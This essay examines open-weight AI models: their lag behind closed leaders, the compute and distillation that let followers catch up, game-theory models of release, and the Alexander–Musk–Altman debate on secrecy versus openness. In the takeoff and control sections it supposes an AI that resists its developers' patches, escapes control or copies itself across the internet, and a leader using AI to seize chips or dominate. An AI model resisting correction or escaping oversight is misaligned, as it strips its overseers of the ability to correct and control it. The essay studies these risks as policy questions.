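Anyone who downloads the weights of a good model still needs enough chips to run it. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for running the model lists 64 or more AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Smaller models need much less hardware. Thinking Machines' Inkling-Small, for example, fits on a single high-end chip. But smaller models are also less capable. On an index that combines many tests, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. People who can afford only one server are therefore further behind than the usual comparisons between open and closed models suggest.

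Alexander objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open, but in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* he explains why he is less worried now. He and other critics in 2016 did not foresee how much computing power AI would need. They imagined that algorithms could leak and that anyone who had them could then do what a leading laboratory does. He writes that in 2026, people who have a model's weights can use the model but cannot improve on it.

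This is a little too strong. People who have the weights can train the model further on a particular kind of work and build better software around it. They could also run a system like the one in *HyperAgents* on rented chips, which could start a small software feedback loop. But Ord's point about the limits of scaffolding applies here, and few people who download weights have enough chips to train a much better model.

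Open weights are most useful to an organization with many chips and no good model, such as a cloud company or a government. If the model were good enough at research, that organization could put thousands of copies to work almost immediately. The leading laboratories would gain less from the weights, because their own models are better, but they could adopt any published idea they had missed and try it on a larger scale. A published breakthrough might therefore help a closed company more than it helped the project that made it.

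Governments can also slow an open developer by restricting its access to chips, even though nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has covered overseas data centres that rent out large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a person familiar with Moonshot, who said that losing all its overseas computing power could lengthen the gap between its major releases from about six months to more than a year. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, was already behind schedule with its next model. Zhipu and DeepSeek are working with Huawei to use Chinese chips, but China still struggles to make enough of them for training.

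An open project could pull ahead and still publish everything if it had more chips than anyone else, because others could read its code but not run it on the same scale. A government could pay for such a project. A Swiss public consortium has already trained a model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. But the consortium, like any other open project in 2026, would need vastly more computing power to lead the world.

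## How far open models trail the leaders, and who chooses to release them

Open developers are usually catching up. In 2026, their best models were two to ten months behind the best closed ones, depending on who measured the lag and which tests they used.

Researchers usually measure the lag by comparing the date an open-weight model reached a certain score with the date a closed model first reached it. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek's open-weight R1 matched several of its scores on 20 January 2025, so open models were 4.3 months behind on those tests. The example comes from *How far behind are open models* (2026), in which the team that runs the coding test WeirdML made about 110 such comparisons across 17 tests.

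*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, points out that this method measures how long ago the leaders were at the followers' current level. How long the followers will take to reach the leaders' current level has to be forecast. If AI speeds up research only at the leading companies, catching up will take longer than past lags suggest.

A lag in months also leaves out the difference in ability, which can grow while the lag stays the same. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had already reached 60.

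The best open model's lag behind the leaders grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports Raschka's latest figures, which run to 3 December 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. By 3 December it was still the best open model, and the lag had grown to 93 days. Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026), a half-joking blog post from June, had used a trend line to predict that the gap would reach zero on about that date.

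### The estimates so far

Epoch AI put the lag at about a year in early 2025. It now uses an index that combines many tests. For each day, it takes the best open model available and finds the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. This method is generous to open models, because one counts as caught up if it comes out ahead in just 5 per cent of resampled versions of the data. It gave a lag of four months for early 2026, which rose to six when Epoch AI required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's.

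Governments have run their own tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) uses a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability and each question a difficulty, and the chance of a right answer depends on the difference between them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared only hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a similar comparison that Epoch made in October.

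| Date | Source | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General index, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | 16 tests in five fields, for DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General index, average since January 2026 | 4 months, or 6 with the stricter match |
| May 2026 | *How far behind are open models* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
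| May 2026 | *How far behind are open models* | Private tests | 8–10 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| August 2026 | Astral Codex Ten | Alexander's overall judgement | About 6 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka, in HeadTopics | One fixed general index | 93 days |

Estimates of how far open models trail fell from Epoch AI's early figure of a year to three months, but most of the difference probably comes from the method. The later figure is an average that goes back to January 2023, so it covers much of the same period. AISI, which used the same hacking tasks throughout, did find that the lag had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. But the WeirdML team found that the lag was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and had grown since then.

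### Why the estimates disagree

A developer can raise a model's score on a public test without making the model much better at anything else. The developer can train it on similar questions, or the test questions can end up in the training data. V4 Pro was about two months behind the American leaders by DeepSeek's own results, but eight months behind by CAISI's. In a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent. CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance, so it could not have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look bad.

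Private tests have problems too. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and faults in the hosting can lower the scores. OpenAI also had access to some of the problems in FrontierMath, a private mathematics test, which may have raised its models' scores. The WeirdML team therefore thinks some of its private tests could overstate the lag, though it suspects the lag on real work is even longer.

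Saturated tests, on which every good model scores above 90 per cent, make the best models look closer in ability than they are. In one of CAISI's mathematics tests, GPT-5.5 scored 99 per cent, V4 Pro 96 and the much weaker GPT-5.4 mini 92.

Replacing old tests with harder ones makes it difficult to compare gaps over time. In Mozilla's September report, the best open model was three points below the leader on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. By late November the gap was 18 points, with Claude Fable 5.2 on 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on 47, according to Tom's Hardware. Closed models had improved, but Artificial Analysis had also changed the tests, so nobody can tell from those two gaps how much further behind the open models fell. Raschka avoids this problem by using one early version of the index, on which the same two models score 368 and 337, although a fixed test will eventually saturate.

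The lag also depends on the kind of work. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July, beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after the announcement, shows K3 behind in cyberattack tests. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. In another test, K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so in about 20 of 41 attempts.

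Laboratories may also have stronger models that they have not released. Epoch AI can include only models with enough public test scores, and it warns that this may make the lag look shorter than it is. Private models matter a good deal to whether a leader could pull away, because a laboratory can use its best model for its own research before selling access to it.

Open models probably trail the leaders by about three months on familiar tasks that are easy to test. A lag of six to eight months seems more likely for harder and less familiar work, which includes most AI research. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) supports this distinction, noting that closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores.

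### How followers catch up

A follower gains some ground just by waiting, because the same performance gets cheaper. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget can afford the leader's present performance in about 11 months.

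But that is the cost of running a model, and a follower also has to train one. If efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, as Tadepalli estimates, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would have to wait two and a half years to make up the difference. DeepSeek needed only a few months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that training R1 took about a tenth of the computing power OpenAI used for o1, though the figure for o1 is a guess. DeepSeek had good ideas of its own, but it also knew from o1 that reasoning models worked.

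That knowledge helps followers a lot even when the leader publishes few details. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of seeing o1. A small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, seven months after its release. Copying still takes time. Even a follower that understood a new model on the day it came out might need three months to train its own version, and the leader would keep working in the meantime.

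Staff take ideas with them when they change jobs, but this probably helps the leaders at least as much as the labs behind them. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after Epoch AI adjusts for the cost of living. Qian cites research on 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom still did six years later.

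Distillation helps followers much more than leaders, and it doesn't need an enormous amount of data. Researchers have distilled R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and the Chinese developer MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. The model being trained can't be too small, though. On a hard mathematics test, R1 scored 79.8 per cent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9.

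Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the computing power a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Distillation also cannot replace all of the trial-and-error training behind a good reasoning model. A joint report by the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes more to distillation. It finds that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models. Several Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. Epoch AI's more cautious estimate is probably more reliable, because the committee was arguing for tougher measures against China.

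These methods also explain why the lag rises and falls. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes cycles in which a leader makes an advance and its rivals identify and copy it. Reasoning models went through one such cycle, and the lag was shortest when R1 completed it.

### What could make the lag longer

The leading labs have been making distillation harder. They hide much of their models' reasoning, which is useful training material, and they could also offer their best models only to selected customers or keep them for their own use. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the lag of Chinese models could reach nine months if such measures work and chips stay scarce. But restricting access can also drive customers away. According to Mint's *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*, the American government's unpredictable approach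 to granting access to advanced models has already pushed some users towards Chinese open-weight ones.

The leaders can also run more copies of the best AI to do research. In April, Epoch AI thought the resulting advantage was noticeable at most, but expected it to grow over the next few years. If it does, the lag could lengthen even if the ratio of leaders' to followers' computing power stays the same. Chinese open-weight developers may also have trouble raising funds. Interconnects expected this to happen as early as the end of 2026 and to affect their models three to nine months later.

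China's government could lengthen the lag by restricting releases. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through a website or app. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases is exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026).

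The commerce ministry says that most AI technology will stay freely exportable, so the rules may change little. But officials could still delay or refuse even a simplified licence for an unusually capable model. The best open model available to the rest of the world would then fall further behind, even if Chinese developers were progressing as fast as before.

A company can make open models trail further behind the leaders by keeping its next model closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen 4. The lag therefore depends on who chooses to release their models as well as on how good their research is.

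### When opening a model pays

Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, use game theory to work out when a developer in a race would release its model. Each developer has a position, which is a number for how advanced its AI is. If it opens its model, outsiders improve the model, able people want to work there, and its position rises. Its rivals rise too, because they can learn from the model and build on it. Each developer cares only about how it stands against its strongest rival:

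- position = starting position + own gain from opening, if it opens + gains from each rival that opens
- payoff = own position − position of the best rival

A developer does better by opening if it gains more than its best rival's position rises. Suppose three developers have positions of 10, 9 and 6, and that each would gain 1 by opening. The leader has a lot to teach, so its model would give the developer in second place 3. The last developer's model would give each rival only 0.3. Suppose also that the model of the developer in second place would give the leader 1.5. The payoffs are:

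| Starting position | Payoff if all stay closed | Payoff if only this developer opens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 − 9 = +1 | 11 − 12 = −1 |
| 9 | 9 − 10 = −1 | 10 − 11.5 = −1.5 |
| 6 | 6 − 10 = −4 | 7 − 10.3 = −3.3 |

Only the last-place developer benefits from opening. When it opens and the other two stay closed, none of the three can do better by changing only its own choice, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The leader stays closed even though its release would add at least 4 to the three developers' combined progress.

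A developer that is behind does not always gain by opening its model. If the last-place developer had found a trick worth 1.5 to the leader, its payoff from opening would fall to 7 − 11.5 = −4.5, and it would stay closed. Mladenovic and colleagues assume that leaders have little to learn from laggards, which is why their model predicts that laggards will open. This assumption is often true, but DeepSeek's R1 showed that a follower can publish something the leaders want to study.

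Developers can also open their models partly, for example by releasing only the weights. Suppose the last developer's work is useless to the leader but would raise the second-place developer's score by 3. If the last developer releases a third of its work, its own score rises from 6 to 6.33 and the second-place developer's rises from 9 to 10, level with the leader. The last developer's payoff, which is its score minus the leader's, improves from −4 to −3.67. If it releases any more, the second-place developer takes the lead and gains three times as much as the last developer does, so the last developer's payoff starts to fall. Releasing everything would lower it to 7 − 12 = −5.

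### How well this fits the record

OpenAI's history fits fairly well. It has kept its strongest models closed since GPT-3. It returned to open weights in August 2025 with gpt-oss. On Epoch AI's index, gpt-oss-120b scored about 141, compared with 150 for GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later. The month before, Alibaba had published the weights of a Qwen model that scored about 146. OpenAI could therefore gain users and goodwill from gpt-oss without helping its strongest rivals much.

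Distance from the leaders does not explain why Meta released one model openly and kept another closed. In July 2024 it released Llama 3.1 openly, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". By Raschka's measure, the largest version of Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind the closed leaders, about as close as Kimi K3.1 Pro was when it came out. In April 2026 Meta was still slightly behind the leaders, but it kept Muse Spark closed. It has said that it plans to open some versions eventually.

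Other followers have also differed on whether to release their models' weights. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* ranked developers by their best models in the summer of 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI came first and second with closed models. Moonshot was third with Kimi K3, whose weights it had promised to release, and Zhipu was fifth with another open-weight model. SpaceXAI and Meta, fourth and sixth, kept theirs closed. HackerNoon's *Open-Source AI Is Being Embraced By China and the US* notes that SpaceXAI's predecessor, xAI, had published the weights of its first model, Grok-1.

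Some Chinese companies have become more open and others less. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models when it released ERNIE 4.5, partly because of R1's success. Alibaba publishes many of its models but has kept some of its largest ones closed since at least 2025, although it has never been the world leader. Moonshot still publishes its weights, but @IT reports that the licence for Kimi K3 is stricter than the one for K2. This fits what the theoretical model predicts for a developer nearing the lead, though Moonshot may simply have needed the money.

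The model leaves out money because it counts only scientific progress as a developer's gain from opening its models. IBM gives away its Granite models and sells consulting and software around them, while Alibaba and Google use open models to attract customers to their cloud services. China's government also supports open-weight developers, partly through a state fund of about $8 billion. The House Homeland Security Committee calls open release a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and finds that companies have now begun to charge for what they built up that way.

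The model also assumes that every developer knows what everyone would gain from a release. It treats the gains as independent, so if two followers publish the same trick, it counts the leader's benefit twice. Developers in the model choose only once, and safety and political beliefs play no part in their choice. Most importantly, nobody has measured the gains. With suitable numbers the model could fit almost any decision, including both of Meta's, so developers' past decisions are only weak evidence for it.

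The leading companies have stopped publishing their best work because they have the most to give away. None of them released the weights of its strongest model in 2026. Open developers are therefore usually followers, regardless of how openness affects the quality of their research. An open developer that caught up would have a new reason to close its next model, and doing so could suddenly lengthen the lag between open models and the leaders by months. A company that lost the lead would have less to lose by publishing, so some of today's closed developers may become open in the next few years.

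## The case against release if the first mover wins

AI companies mostly decide on commercial grounds whether to release a model, but OpenAI's founders began with an argument about safety. In December 2015 its co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, told the journalist Steven Levy that they thought many AIs would be better than a few. Altman expected OpenAI's AI to surpass human intelligence one day, and promised that everyone could use it because it would be open source. Levy asked whether open-sourcing it would help a Dr. Evil. Altman replied that most people are good and together can contain the bad ones, and he expected many AIs to do the same. He was more afraid of one AI vastly more powerful than the rest, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or if Dr. Evil got hold of it. Musk agreed, saying in a remark Bostrom quotes that if everyone has AI, no small group can have "AI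 superpower".

OpenAI's launch announcement was a little more cautious. It called for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", as reproduced in Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, and in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). The version now on OpenAI's website leaves out "safely".

### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Scott Alexander answered Musk and Altman the same month in *Should AI Be Open?*, published on Slate Star Codex. He thought their discussion of who would use a superintelligent AI took for granted that its users could control it. Alexander doubted that the first people to build one could do so, and Dr. Evil would need that control to use it.

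He therefore imagined a race between two other researchers. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could escape control and destroy humanity, so he will test his for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about this and just wants to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. Alexander had hoped the race would be unfair, because the best researchers would see the danger and join Dr. Good. But if Dr. Good publishes his designs before he has finished testing them, Dr. Amoral can download them and skip the tests.

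The argument has four premises:

1. Takeoff may be fast, which leaves people little time to correct a mistake.
2. Control may be hard, so an AI that nobody has tested carefully may be very dangerous.
3. Careful developers therefore need extra time before they run their most advanced designs.
4. Open release gives those designs to the least careful developer, who will not wait.

Alexander based the first premise partly on evolution. It took about 20 million years to get from animals like cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get from spears to nuclear weapons. He suggested that once researchers understood the basic principles of intelligence, they might get from cow-level intelligence to far beyond human level just by making the system bigger. Christiano's objection to the chimpanzee comparison applies here too. Models have since become enormously bigger and much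 more capable, but this took years.

To support the second premise, Alexander pointed out that computers do what people tell them, which is often not what people meant. Excellent engineers had worked on Google Maps for years and tens of millions of people used it, but it still occasionally sent drivers towards a cliff. Google can patch its maps, but an AI more powerful than its developers might resist a patch. Tests on a weak AI might not reveal the problem, because a weak AI has fewer ways to do harm.

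Nobody has settled whether control is hard. In a June 2026 interview with Reed (2026), Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute, said the leading companies' plans for controlling superintelligence could work, but that nobody had a strong argument that they would. That uncertainty is enough for Alexander's argument, because even a moderate chance of losing control would be a good reason for Dr. Good to keep testing.

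### If takeoff is slow or control is easy

Alexander's conclusion needs both a fast takeoff and hard control. He accepted that openness makes the most sense if AI improves slowly and people can control it easily. The other combinations are less clear:

| | Control is hard | Control is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff is fast | One careless developer could cause a disaster before anyone can respond, and release makes this more likely | One group could gain lasting power, and release could either prevent this or help the wrong group |
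| Takeoff is slow | People can find and fix faults in weaker AIs first, but release makes it harder for a careful leader to wait | Monopoly and misuse are the main worries, and the case for release is strongest |

If takeoff is fast but control is easy, Dr. Evil becomes a real danger. Alexander thought this was another reason not to give him the research. But in this case the argument for secrecy depends on who is ahead. Dr. Evil could be ahead and keep his own work secret, and then everyone else would be safer if he published it.

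If takeoff is slow but control is hard, a careless developer's early failures would probably do limited damage, and other developers could learn from them. This weakens Alexander's argument, though some faults might appear only in the most capable systems.

His argument also assumes that the first mover wins. If Dr. Good finishes a month after Dr. Amoral but his AI can still contain Dr. Amoral's carelessly built one, publishing the designs does much less harm.

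Alexander illustrated the danger with an alternative history of the atomic bomb. In the 1920s, some well-meaning people fear that one country will control the world's uranium. They invent a bomb that anyone can make from car parts, but it destroys half the planet if the builder makes a mistake. They then mail the instructions to every household. The story makes the argument look stronger than it is, because the chips needed to train a leading AI model, unlike car parts, are available to very few people.

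### What OpenAI's founders wrote in private

On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay. He wrote that OpenAI's approach might be "actually very dangerous" and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. The emails came out in Musk's lawsuit against Altman, and Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026) reproduces them.

Musk forwarded the message to Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, who did not dispute the argument. Sutskever summarised it as a warning that an unscrupulous person with an "overwhelming amount of hardware" could use published work to build an unsafe AI that went through a hard takeoff. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science".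 Until then, he thought, sharing everything was the right strategy because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered "Yup" less than an hour after Hassabis wrote.

About three weeks after the launch, Sutskever and Musk had privately agreed to stop sharing the science at the stage when Altman's public argument would matter most. A company can still share the benefits of AI without sharing the science, for example by letting everyone use its model without publishing the weights. But those users depend on the company to keep offering the model on fair terms, so they have little protection if the company becomes too powerful.

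Sutskever's mention of hardware also means that fewer people could be Dr. Amoral. In July 2017, according to emails published by OpenAI, Sutskever saw reason to believe that AGI would ultimately need less than $10 billion of hardware. Anthropic now spends almost that much on computing and infrastructure in a quarter. Anyone with that much money can also hire good researchers, and would save less time by reading Dr. Good's work than an amateur would. Secrecy therefore helps most against a developer who has plenty of chips but poor ideas.

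Bostrom thought a plan like Sutskever's might make sense for a different reason. If dangerous AI is still far away, most of what a developer publishes now would spread before the critical stage anyway, so early openness has little downside. However, a developer that can close later cannot credibly promise to share advanced AI, and such a promise was one of the main reasons for being open.

OpenAI and Musk later fought over what OpenAI had promised. OpenAI (2024) published part of Sutskever's email as evidence that Musk knew its mission did not require it to open-source AGI. Musk's lawyer told the jury that the company had abandoned its commitment to open source and safety after a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023 (Michigan Public, 2026). The jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 because he had sued too late. Goldman (2026) explains in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion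 lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original non-profit structure.

### How a lead can pay for safety

Bostrom expected openness to make the race closer, so that it would be harder for the leader to pause or to accept a safety measure that reduces its AI's effectiveness. His version of the argument does not depend on anyone being evil, or even on a very fast takeoff.

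A pause might be necessary because some control methods depend on the details of the finished AI. Bostrom supposes that designing, building and testing such a method takes six months after the rest of the system works. A developer with an eight-month lead can finish this work and still be two months ahead. If its lead is only two months, a rival will have an equally capable AI four months before the control method is ready. The leader then has to skip the work or hope that the rival is just as careful.

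More rivals make this hope less realistic. Suppose each developer has a 5 per cent chance, independently of the others, of being reckless enough to go ahead without safeguards. The chance that at least one is reckless is 14 per cent with three developers and 64 per cent with 20. Publishing code adds only those developers who have the chips to use it, so the increase may be much smaller than the number of downloads suggests.

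How long a leader can pause also depends on how fast its rivals work. A follower that is six months behind and works half as fast needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models restraint in AI development with a follower like this, and finds that the leader can spend about 12 months on safety before the follower overtakes it. That result is mostly an assumption, because the 12-month catch-up time is one of the model's fixed inputs. If the leader publishes its work, the follower could catch up much sooner.

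Nobody knows in advance how long the safety work will take. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models developers that slow down to keep risk under control, following rules designed to use up exactly a 12-month lead. If safety research is half as productive as expected, the developer needs a lead of about 25 months, and if it is a quarter as productive, 52 months. These figures depend on assumed levels of risk, but they show that a lead that seemed long enough could easily be far too short.

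In 2026, secrecy alone would not let the leading company pause for six months. Other closed companies are closer behind it than the open developers are, and one of them would probably pass it during that time even if nobody published anything. Withholding weights leaves a careful leader with fewer rivals to worry about, but to pause for long it would also need an agreement with the remaining ones.

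Bostrom's other concern is that safety might reduce performance. He gives the example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. For simplicity, we can treat speed as ability and suppose the leader is six months ahead. If ability doubles every year, the leader is 1.41 times as capable as its rival, and a safety measure that halves its performance would put it behind. If ability doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. It would still be 32 times as capable after the halving, but a hundredfold slowdown would put it behind.

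A fast takeoff can therefore make a short lead valuable to a careful developer, as long as it keeps its improvements to itself. The advantage would not last, because an AI slowed by safety measures would also do research more slowly. Bostrom thought the leader might need it only until someone found a way to make AI safe that slowed it less. If there was no such way, the leader could use the time to seek a worldwide agreement to prevent the unsafe version. He had in mind a singleton, his term for a world order that can make decisions at the highest level and solve major coordination problems. A singleton could be a democracy or a dictatorship run by the winner.

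### Whether to trust Dr. Good

Hibbard answered Alexander in March 2016 by asking how anyone knows that Dr. Good is good. He did not think people should trust their future to any organisation that builds AI in secret, whatever it says about its intentions.

The emails between OpenAI's founders show why this is a serious objection. In September 2017 Sutskever wrote to Musk about Musk's worry that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship". That autumn Musk wanted majority ownership of a new for-profit OpenAI, initial control of its board and the job of chief executive. OpenAI says it refused because no individual should have absolute control over the organisation. This account comes from one side in a lawsuit, but the people who wanted to protect the world from a dictator clearly did not trust one another with that power, even though each could have thought of himself as Dr. Good.

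Hibbard also rejected Alexander's view that a slow takeoff would lead to many AIs of roughly equal ability, since he expected a few large ones to dominate. He most feared that their owners would use them to manipulate society. Companies already offered free services in exchange for influence over what people buy and how they vote. An AI could hide persuasion in ordinary conversation or create subtle peer pressure, and people could resist only if they knew what was happening.

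Alexander was much less worried about monopoly. Microsoft once seemed likely to control the internet, he wrote, but Apple and Google overtook it. He also argued that governments could break up an AI company that grew too powerful or regulate how it used AI. Hibbard replied that AI is so complicated that regulators could easily end up serving the industry. He thought an informed public could prevent this.

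Alexander's examples offer little reassurance if the first mover wins, because governments and competitors had years to respond to Microsoft and would not have years in a fast takeoff. Alexander recognised this, but argued that even if Google secretly built an AI more powerful than the American government and took over the world, this would be far less bad than human extinction. He also noted that the United States had mostly failed to exploit its monopoly on nuclear weapons. But that monopoly ended after four years, and having nuclear weapons did not enable the United States to build better ones at an accelerating rate.

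Most people would agree that extinction is worse than rule by Google, but the choice between secrecy and release also depends on how likely each outcome is. Suppose permanent dictatorship is a tenth as bad as extinction. Secrecy is then worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than one percentage point for every ten it adds to the probability of dictatorship, and nobody can estimate either change well.

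If the first mover wins, there are strong cases for both secrecy and openness. People who mainly fear a careless winner will want to keep the designs from Dr. Amoral, while those who mainly fear a selfish one will want others to have the designs too. Alexander's argument is convincing only to the extent that losing control of AI is the more likely danger, or so much worse that the likelihood hardly matters.

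### Sharing less than everything

A developer can do a good deal to protect outsiders without publishing its weights. Bostrom thought sharing safety techniques was clearly good, as long as it didn't reveal too much about how to build the AI. If Dr. Good's safety tests take a year to develop and a week to run, publishing them lets Dr. Amoral be much more careful by adding only a week of testing.

Outside researchers may be better than developers at finding some problems. Bostrom argues that developers can easily fool themselves about whether their AI is safe, because they get less objective feedback about safety than about performance. Outsiders are less exposed to the company's groupthink and may care more about the public benefit. Some would need to work with the actual system, but a company could give selected researchers supervised access without letting everyone download it.

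Openness about capabilities especially helps governments, who can see when one project is pulling ahead and where they would need to intervene. But it could also make the race worse, because a company that discovers it is only slightly behind may cut its safety work to take the lead. Bostrom cites a simple model in which more information about rivals' capabilities lowers the chance of solving the control problem, even when the information doesn't help anyone build AI. A developer could reduce this danger by telling a neutral inspector what its AI can do and keeping the details from its competitors.

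Openness about an AI's goals could show the public whether Dr. Good's intentions are good. Krakovna strongly opposed releasing everything needed to run an AGI, because anyone with enough computing power could run it and it might be impossible to stop it from copying itself across the internet. As a compromise, she suggested publishing only the code that specifies the AI's goals. This works less well for today's models, because their behaviour depends on an enormous amount of training and they may not learn the goal written in the training code. A company can still publish its rules for the model and the results of tests of whether the model follows them.

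Krakovna also warned that it is hard to verify how much a company is sharing. Hibbard's favourite example of the need for open source was Volkswagen, which used trade secrecy to hide that its emissions software did not do what the company claimed. But researchers exposed Volkswagen by measuring exhaust from its cars on the road, without seeing the code. This suggests that independent testing could reveal a lot about an AI even if its weights stay private. Such testing works only if the company cannot give the testers a different model from the one it uses itself, so inspectors would need access to its computers as well as its products.

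Hibbard thought secret projects would be hard to hide because they would use so much computing power and have to interact with the world. He expected governments, perhaps with the help of AI, to find and stop them if the public demanded it. This seems plausible for a secret data centre. It would be harder to notice that a well-known company was using its ordinary data centres to run a much better model than the one it sold.

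Companies could also share the profits, for example by owning parts of one another. Suppose hurrying gives a developer a 60 per cent chance of winning the race but a 20 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. Being careful lowers these chances to 40 and 10 per cent. If the loser gets nothing, the developer can expect 0.8 × 0.6, or 48 per cent, of the prize by hurrying, and 0.9 × 0.4, or 36 per cent, by being careful, so it will hurry. If a loser gets 60 per cent as much as a winner, being careful becomes slightly better, at 68 per cent against 67. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests that competitors may have to share a great deal before being careful is the better choice.

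Governments could instead agree to slow all developers down, so that none has to give up its lead to work on safety. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) discuss Plan A, a proposal that combines a slowdown with measures to spread AI's power widely and keep the process reversible. Change would still be fast under this plan, with only 8 per cent of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s.

Such an agreement may become harder to enforce over time, because computing power keeps growing while research is paused. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the time a follower would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of a mutual pause to less than six after two years. Inspectors would then have about half as long to detect cheating and respond.

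### When release comes too late

A closed developer could promise to publish everything once it had made its AI safe. This would avoid giving Dr. Amoral an untested design, and in theory everyone would still get the technology. But the developer might have an unbeatable lead by then. If it had used its AI to acquire nine-tenths of the world's AI chips, its rivals would get the same software, but the developer would still have nine times their combined computing power.

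Publishing sooner would do more to prevent domination, but the leader might not have finished the safety work. If that work takes six months and the leader needs nine to get control of most of the chips, it has three months after that to publish a safe design that rivals can still use. If the work takes a year, there is no such period, and the leader has to choose between publishing an AI it does not know how to control and keeping one that could make it permanently dominant.

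Anyone relying on a promise of later release therefore has to make it enforceable while the leading company can still be forced to keep it. A government could write the conditions for release into law and give inspectors access before the lead becomes decisive, or require the company to leave enough chips for others. If the government waits until the company announces that its AI is safe, it may be unable to make the company share anything.

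## The case for release if there is no large first-mover advantage

If rivals always catch up before the leader can do anything permanent with its lead, keeping a design secret does much less to protect the world from careless developers, because one of them will probably have something similar within months. Dr. Good can still delay Dr. Amoral by keeping the design secret, but neither of them will control the future by finishing first.

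The case for release also becomes weaker. Musk and Altman wanted to share AI so that no small group could dominate everyone else, which is less necessary if the leader cannot dominate anyway. A few companies could still charge high prices and dictate terms for years. But people who doubt that being first matters much cannot consistently give the risk of one AI company controlling the world as their main reason for publishing weights.

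Most of the other costs and benefits depend less on who arrives first:

| | Large first-mover advantage | No large first-mover advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy protects a careful leader's lead | Possibly decisive, if the leader really is careful | Gains a few months at most |
| Release prevents domination | Possibly decisive, if it comes early enough | Matters little, because rivals catch up anyway |
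| Careless developers get better designs | One of them could win and settle everyone's future | They could do harm, but others may be able to respond |
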